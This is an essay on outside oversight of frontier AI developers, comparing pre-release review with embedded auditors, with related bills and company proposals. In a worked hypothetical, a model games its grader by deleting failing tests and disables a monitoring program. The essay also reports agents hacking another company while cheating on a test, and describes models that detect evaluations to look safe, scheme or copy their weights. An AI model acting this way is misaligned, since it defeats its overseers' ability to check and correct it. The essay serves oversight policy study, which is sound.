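# Expert opinion on AI oversight: review before release or auditors inside the company

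## Two designs for outside oversight and the ways expert opinion is recorded

Outside oversight of AI developers means that people who do not work for an AI company check its models, its conduct or both, and report what they find. The most relevant companies here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that does the checking, usually by running evaluations. In an evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, sometimes to learn what it can do and sometimes to catch it misbehaving (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

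Outside oversight can take two main forms. Release-gated review is an assessment that a model must undergo, and in stricter versions pass, before its developer releases it to the public. Embedded auditing is assessment by independent outsiders who work inside the developer for a period, with access close to an employee's. (Many people write "embedded evaluation" or "embedded assessors" instead.) A developer can be subject to both at once. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies promised embedded auditing in September 2026, some weeks after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

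The same few evaluators work in both roles. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. The UK and US governments also run evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both were originally called "AI Safety Institutes", and OpenAI listed them under that name, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

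### Timing, object, access and power

A release review happens around a date the developer picks. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days with a model called Astra and got four, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Embedded auditors stay longer. When Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed the idea to the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for a team with "ongoing" access that would look at training as well as completed models. The pilots OpenAI agreed to that November are shorter than "ongoing" suggests, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research. Some assessments fit neither pattern. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February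 to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a fixed window of one month assessing AI agents in use inside four companies, without tying the work to any release.

The two designs also differ in what they assess. Release reviewers examine a model, ideally the final checkpoint, which is the finished version among the many that developers save during training. Embedded auditors can examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues favour the wider scope because, they argue, risk comes from the interaction between software, hardware and governance, so someone who tests one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the company. They also point out that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, through internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model in its own work, often before the public has it.

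Still, auditors placed inside a company may not get to examine the organisation itself. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noted that none of OpenAI's four pilots covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

Outside evaluators can be given different degrees of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator types prompts and reads replies. At higher levels, the evaluator also gets the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), then training records, then conversations with staff. METR's ideal, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic has given METR something fairly close to this. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator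 METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the system access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. Transluce has narrower access at OpenAI. It gets a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts, and OpenAI decides on every further request. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

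A secure enclave is a locked-down computing environment in which an auditor can analyse sensitive material without taking it away. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) quotes Carly Tryens, who places it between "share everything" and "share nothing". But the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that handing an auditor a million documents has the same effect as handing over none.

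Given all this variation, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how far an audit should be trusted. At the first level, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

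Blocking power is the legal or contractual authority to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model. Strict release-gated review includes it by definition, since a model that fails is not released. Much of today's review lacks this power. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, observed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test before release and already use third parties, but that these tests are not binding. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required third-party evaluation. European rules come nearest to requiring it, through a Code of Practice that companies may sign. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the code sets out cases in which signatories need an independent assessment.

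Embedded auditors also lack blocking power, at least as Amodei first proposed them. He wanted them to verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models, and he cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their influence comes from publishing, so it depends on editorial independence, an evaluator's right to decide what its report concludes and publishes without the developer's approval. NDTV reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its permission to publish anything.

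### One model followed from training to release

To see the difference, suppose a developer trains a model, Larch, to write software. From January to March it uses reinforcement learning, a method in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The grader rewards Larch whenever all the tests on a program pass, even if Larch has deleted the ones that failed, so Larch learns to delete failing tests. An engineer notices the flaw in February and repairs the grader, but to save money the team continues training from a checkpoint that already has the habit.

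Release reviewers see none of this because their review has not started. Embedded auditors with good access could read the training records, run their own experiments on the February checkpoint and ask the engineer why the team did not go back further. Outsiders have begun to get this kind of material. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes, include access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training.

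In April the developer puts Larch to work on its own code. One night, during a long task, Larch switches off a monitoring program that keeps interrupting it. The company suspends Larch for a week, adds a safeguard and then resumes using it. Again, release reviewers know of the episode only if the company tells them. An embedded team could read the incident report and check whether the company followed its own rules when it switched Larch back on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar real case. Limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests.

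Larch is due for release in June. Reviewers get ten working days with what should be the final checkpoint. They test its hacking skills, its knowledge of biology and its honesty, and Larch behaves well throughout. Later training may have removed the bad habit, or Larch may be showing evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research defines as a model's capability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour accordingly. A deceptive model with that capability could look harmless in every test and act differently in use. The reviewers have a hard time telling which explanation is right from ten days of good behaviour, while the embedded team at least knows what to look for.

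An embedded team can miss things that release reviewers would examine. If its agreement covers only training and internal use, it may never examine the safeguards around the public product, such as the filters meant to block requests for help with a cyberattack. Release reviewers would try to break those safeguards in the version customers will get, if they are given that version. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

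Each design can also give the other useful information. Larch's embedded team could pass its February and April findings to the release reviewers, who would then write tests for deleted checks and disabled monitors. A regulator with blocking power could hold the release until the developer showed that it had corrected the behavior. The reviewers could also pass on an odd result in June, and the embedded team could go back to the training records to investigate it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a mixture of this kind: periodic deep assessments of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, extra reviews when a company releases a model or has a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists testing and auditing alongside embedded evaluators among five principles for a law. In practice, the two designs are still only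 weakly connected. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, Transluce will learn in that assessment how evaluation results inform release decisions, though this falls short of taking part in them.

### What counts as evidence of expert opinion

Evidence of expert opinion on these designs comes from one-off surveys, Delphi studies, open letters, company pledges and papers with many authors. These sources differ widely in what they can show, even in principle.

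In a one-off survey, researchers pick a group, ask everyone in it the same questions and count the answers. They often ask how far people agree with a statement, such as "developers should let outsiders test a model before release", typically on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", as the Centre for the Governance of AI did in its 2023 survey. The headline figure usually combines the top two steps, so it doesn't show how many people agreed only somewhat. It also depends on whether "don't know" answers are counted. If 60 of 80 respondents agree, 10 disagree and 10 don't know, agreement is 75% of all respondents but 86% of those with an opinion.

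The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. If the researchers had invited 200 people to get those 80 answers, the response rate would be 40%. The 60 who agreed are 75% of respondents but only 30% of the people invited. Support in the whole group could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 120 who didn't answer agree, to 90%, if they all do. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but people who care about a subject are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and researchers cannot tell from the survey alone how much this affects the result. A high response rate doesn't help if the researchers invited an unrepresentative group.

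Another limit of agreement scales is that a respondent can strongly agree with both review before release and auditors inside the company. High agreement with each doesn't show which one experts would choose if money, staff or political attention ran short. To find that out, researchers have to ask people to rank the options or trade one against the other.

A Delphi study surveys the same experts in several rounds. After each round, the experts see the group's answers, sometimes with the reasons given, and may revise their own. This lets researchers track how each person's views change. When support rises between two surveys of different people, some may have changed their minds, or the researchers may have asked people who already held different views. In a Delphi study, however, it can be hard to tell whether experts converged because they heard a good argument or because they didn't want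 to be outliers. Dissenters may also drop out between rounds, making the group appear to have reached a consensus.

Open letters record the views of people who chose to sign them. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,134. That number is strong evidence that many insiders would back the letter's wording, but it doesn't show what proportion of insiders agree, since nobody recorded who read the letter and declined. The signers' reasons are also mostly unknown. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 267 anonymous signatories and only 70 with a public comment. Letters can still make precise demands, as when over 100 researchers asked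 in September 2026 for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent".

A company pledge shows what the company's leaders were willing to promise in public, and they may have had commercial or political reasons to promise it. It is poor evidence of what the company's researchers believe. Its advantage over a survey answer is that outsiders can later compare it with what the company did. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, but by November safety researchers were telling reporters that the actual terms fell far short, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

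Papers with many authors give the most detail. Brundage and 47 co-authors set out who should audit what, with which access and how often, at greater length than any questionnaire could. But according to a footnote on the first page, being an author does not imply endorsing every claim in the paper, except for the corresponding author, and no author's employer endorses it by association. Someone who reviewed one section may therefore disagree with another. The 48 are also a group of collaborators, and several are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would do the auditing the paper calls for. Those contributors know auditing better than almost anyone, but they also have a stake in there being more of it.

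## The case for review before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued for review before release by comparing frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He proposed a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release.

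Anthropic had previously asked for much less. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei wrote, nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take, so the company backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He changed his mind about the law after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through hacking. By then, he thought, the dangers were definite enough to test for.

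### Why release makes a good checkpoint

A release is easy to identify, and a law can attach duties to its date, the product and the company responsible. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier AI, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, excluding sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A court could decide whether a developer has done this. Training has no such clear boundary, because developers return to old checkpoints and often continue training a model that is already in use.

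Release also increases the number of people who can misuse a model. A model can be dangerous before release, but until then the people who can misuse it are mostly the developer's own staff. Afterwards they include anyone with an account. Some releases are also impossible to undo. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it the same day. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does, anyone can copy them, run them and remove the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would let the US government order a developer to stop distributing a model, but no order can retrieve the copies. For such models, therefore, only a check before release can work. Many models are released this way. An article quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Chinese labs published weights for new flagship models nearly every month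 in 2026.

Making release conditional on review gives reviewers leverage over the developer. The developer has spent heavily on the model and earns nothing from customers until they can use it, so it has a good reason to give reviewers what they ask for. Reviewers have the same leverage over foreign companies that want to sell in the reviewers' country.

Finally, a reviewer can test a finished model from outside the company. The reviewer needs access to the model, computing power and good tests, but doesn't need to work at the company or see its code. This protects the developer's trade secrets and helps the reviewer stay independent. It may also be the only arrangement some companies would accept. Hot Air argues that no Chinese company would let Western auditors into its labs, but a Chinese company could still submit a finished model in return for access to the American market.

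The claim about leverage is probably the weakest of these. If a model can do useful research, its developer benefits from it even without customers, so a delayed release hurts the developer less.

### Hassabis's standards body and the White House plan

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a new American body to do the reviewing. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, he proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The new body would also get most of its money from industry, because it would have to hire excellent engineers and buy a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives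 of open-source developers.

The body would decide which models count as "frontier" by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update as models improve. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test what the models can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and look for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was made and whether or not its weights were public. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

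Hassabis also planned for some of the ways such tests can fail. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to do well on them. It could also replace tests every quarter. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, a much broader role than FINRA has with stockbrokers.

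Amodei and Hassabis differ mainly on how soon review should become compulsory and who should run it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens, while Hassabis would start with voluntary review by an industry-funded body. Both want the United States to set the terms, and neither wants rules for the whole industry.

Hassabis discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing labs before he published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the administration's response very positive, said that the heads of the other major labs agreed "at a high level", and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.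 These are his own accounts of private conversations, and labs that agree at a high level may still differ widely over who may block what. Still, a week later Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that support was building. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought the prospect real enough to discuss how the government should design the body. Nguyen had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi had been the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

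In May, two months before Hassabis's essay, the White House considered vetting models before release. The Trump administration had favoured leaving AI companies alone until the alarm over Mythos. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order around the start of June to set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary.

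After a dispute over a security vulnerability, the Commerce Department blocked access to Anthropic's model Fable through export controls, using powers that Congress created for other purposes. LawAI, a legal research institute, took no position on whether this was wise, but objected that the government had been caught by surprise, relied on powers of doubtful legality and gave the company no due process. Even people who dislike the idea of blocking power have a good reason to write it into law, because in an emergency a government will probably try to stop a model with or without a proper procedure. A statute can at least require evidence, set deadlines and provide an appeal.

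### What current laws and bills would do

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills with the EU AI Act by the think tank CSIS, found that governments are moving towards similar broad outlines but disagree on definitions and scope. Those disagreements matter a great deal here, because two laws can both require "testing" while only one gives anyone the power to stop a model.

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But providers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The duties apply mainly when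 a provider places a model on the market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point, so the duties may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes some duties when a frontier model is released and others on the company as a whole. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but no official approves the report or can block the release. Amodei groups SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois as transparency legislation. However, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its own use, which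 suggested to him that companies will file one document for the law and follow a different one in practice.

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, has not passed Congress. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, and *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. Like SB 53, it would require a public report by the day of deployment, but most of its other duties apply to the company rather than to each release. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department and give the assessor access to its records, systems and staff. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company keeps catastrophic risk, including the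 risk from internal use, at an acceptable level. The developer could release a model without waiting for a favourable report.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. An assessor that finds such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order for 90 days at a time. The company could demand a hearing and later go to court, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make this the only procedure federal officials could use to restrict a model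 on such grounds, which would rule out another improvised response like the one to Fable.

Some members of Congress want stricter review. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for compulsory government review of the most advanced models and thinks third-party audits are not enough. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have made the Department of Energy, which already runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, responsible for approving models before release.

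Anthropic's own proposals have varied in strength. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay deployments that posed a catastrophic risk. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) says the draft set the threshold for blocking at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, but the draft's procedure differed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have had to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block anything, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft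 would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic then promised to rewrite that wording.

These schemes differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Larch, the model from the earlier example, behaves perfectly for ten days, but its reviewers suspect that it has detected the test. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, Larch would need a pass, and the reviewers could withhold it until they had better evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larch would go on sale, because such a suspicion is far from a finding of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft would have made the government's task even harder. Tests of frontier models will often be inconclusive, so the choice of default may affect more releases than the exact threshold for harm.

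### Cost, delay and capture

The most practical objection is that compulsory review can create a queue. amuse describes a hypothetical city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors works like a ban on bridges. A developer that waits months for an assessor loses sales, and people who could have used the model lose its benefits.

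A deadline would cap the delay, but it would also shift the risk of a slow review from the developer to the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate every frontier model before release but can't block one. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute concluded that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up.

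The remedy in both cases is more reviewers, and that looks affordable because so few companies are involved. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks that, at this scale, government assessors could work faster than a private industry built from scratch. A careful review also doesn't have to take nine months. AEF-1's minimum of 20 working days would just fit into Hassabis's 30 days if developers handed over their models at the start.

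Critics also doubt whether officials will test for the right things. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the article treats the episode as a warning against restricting models based on predictions. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that a fixed list of safety requirements could easily put 95% of a company's compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. He proposed letting the government block models only over the four dangers he had named, with protections against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, while Hassabis proposed changing the tests continually.

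Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it. This could happen through costs, which The Blaze thinks large companies can absorb more easily than new rivals. The proposals try to avoid this by exempting small developers. Anthropic's June framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Hot Air quotes a complaint that this compute threshold, which also appeared in draft legislation Anthropic circulated, is about 1% of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. The complaint has merit on computing power, though the June version's financial test would still protect a start-up. Hassabis's benchmarks may stay useful longer than either compute threshold, because they measure what a model can do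 instead of how much computing power was used to train it.

The reviewers may also lack independence. Hot Air argues that the evaluators Amodei would empower are legally separate from Anthropic but come from the same movement, with shared funders and close personal ties, so a law based on his ideas would let Anthropic's friends inspect its competitors. The article is hostile and much of it is insinuation, but the worry is reasonable because few people outside the companies and this small circle have the skills for the work. The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from having financial interests in each other, let the Commerce Department revoke an assessor's licence if it lost its independence, and have Congress's own auditors study the market for assessors every year. Hassabis's body looks more vulnerable, since the companies it reviews would pay most of its budget. A government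 agency would avoid that dependence but expose the reviewers to political pressure.

A further objection is that review would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. According to the article in Hot Air, one Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Review at the point of sale partly answers this objection, because a rule about the US market can apply to everyone who sells there, but it can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights that Americans then download.

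### Amodei's plan to move the checkpoint earlier

The most serious objection to release review is that it comes too late, because a developer may already have used the model internally to build the next one. Amodei accepted this objection in a plan he published on 30 November, which would extend the government's power to earlier stages. Several of the plan's five principles reuse the mechanisms of release review almost unchanged.

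A company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or commercial release. An agency would also set capability levels that no model may pass without matching safety and security measures. Under this rule, as Hot Air summarises it, the agency could block a model that is too capable for its safeguards even if it poses no imminent danger. The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating six weeks earlier required proof of imminent danger. The essay also goes beyond the draft on state law. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, says that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused by carelessness, even if they had complied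 with the law.

The most novel part is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The agency could lengthen the wait. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the rule to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.

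Under these rules, Larch's developer would need one risk assessment before training started in January and another before it used Larch to work on the company's own code in April. If Larch were much more capable than the model before it, the waiting period would prevent the developer from using it to work on its successor until June at the earliest. In the meantime, testers could look for the habit of deleting failed tests, and the government could forbid internal use until the developer had fixed it. Officials could still review Larch at release, but they would already have had several chances to say no.

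annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had worked out a similar rule in more detail a few weeks before. Whenever a developer wants to use a checkpoint internally, it first sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. It may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Training may continue during the wait. If it had to stop, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

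In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of a wait before release using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but the delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the new one waits. This is strong evidence against the wait as a way to gain a year or two, but weaker evidence against it as a time for testing. A 60-day wait would give outside evaluators more than four times the two weeks' notice they often get today,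 though Anthropic's 14 days would give them no more than they have now.

The plan's reception was mixed at best. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the response outside Anthropic as chilly. OpenAI's leaders published a post the same day supporting common safety standards for superintelligence, though this falls short of endorsing Amodei's five principles. Others thought he asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) reports safety experts' criticism that the plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

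Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the politics may become easier in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

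Moving the review earlier also gives up an advantage of reviewing at release, which is that everyone can see a release. Nobody outside a company can see when its engineers first put a new model to work on the next one. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a model checkpoint exists, but not to find out whether the company is running another that it never filed. To enforce a rule about internal use, a regulator has to trust the company or have someone inside it. Amodei's plan therefore requires every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would work for the government or for government-licensed private organisations.

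## The case for auditors inside the company

The case for putting auditors inside AI companies began with the complaint that review before release comes too late. Carmakers crash-test new cars before selling them because the people most at risk are those who will ride in them. Powerful AI is different, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), because it can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's servers.

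METR described three dangers that a model can pose before release. Thieves could steal its weights and use them to do harm. Employees could misuse the model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. And AI agents with goals that nobody intended could sabotage the company's research, copy their own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help them, perhaps even during training. A test shortly before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Theft is especially hard to guard against because the weights can still be stolen after the company stops using the model.

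METR left most of its remedies to the company. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what future models could do, secure their weights, monitor their agents and disclose their policies. Independent experts would scrutinise these measures, but METR didn't ask for those experts to work inside the company. Apollo Research published a primer on internal deployment in April 2025, and by September 2026 it was asking for much more. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

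Apollo's position does not follow from METR's without several more steps of argument. Someone can accept that models are dangerous before release and still think outsiders could test them earlier from their own offices.

### What can go wrong before release

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." His claim is too strong when applied to misuse by the public. METR had conceded in a footnote that testing before release can prevent criminals from using a model for hacking and can keep knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading widely.

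Hobbhahn's argument is stronger for a company's own use of its models, though some of the dangers there don't require a resident auditor. On an occasional visit, a security firm can test how well a company guards its weights. An evaluator can test a checkpoint remotely for dangerous capabilities, provided the developer hands it over before using it. Evidence that staff misused models, or that agents misbehaved on internal tasks, is harder to get. It is in the logs of what people and agents did on the company's systems and in what engineers remember, so remote testing won't reveal it.

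### Why the finished model isn't enough

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test setting. Evaluation awareness adds to the difficulty, and Apollo Research cites it as a reason to give evaluators deeper access.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI illustrates what that access is for. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. A reviewer with only the finished model could make a fair attempt at assessing the claim about tests, but would need records to assess the claims about training and internal use, because those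 concern past events.

Records have limits too. The auditors of Larch, the model in the earlier example, would have to spot the flawed grader among a great deal of other material, then find out whether later training had removed the habit of deleting tests. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, takes different skills from building models, and that an outside organisation can develop those skills by working with several developers. This depends on such assessments becoming normal across the industry, because outsiders with access to only one company would have little to compare.

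Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that as evaluators widen their scope from a model to a system to several interacting agents, more sources of variation affect the result. "It's a mess," she said. Auditors inside a company would have more evidence than release reviewers, but this problem would affect them even more because they would be judging something larger, with less settled methods.

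### Risks in how the company works

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies. They call it an "abstraction error" to judge a company by one sound part.

Auditors may examine the wrong model. A developer has many at any time, including old checkpoints, research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. The public version of Larch could pass every test while engineers used another version with fewer restrictions. The company may also change the product after the audit, by loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, in which case the auditors' conclusion no longer applies.

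Parts that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help carry it out when software breaks the job into many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. A company may protect its public product well but leave its training servers exposed. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards that the auditors tested.

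To avoid these errors, auditors would need to know what computing hardware the company has and what the company is using it for. They would also need to know who approves risky decisions, how the company responds to incidents and whether its staff tend to cut corners.

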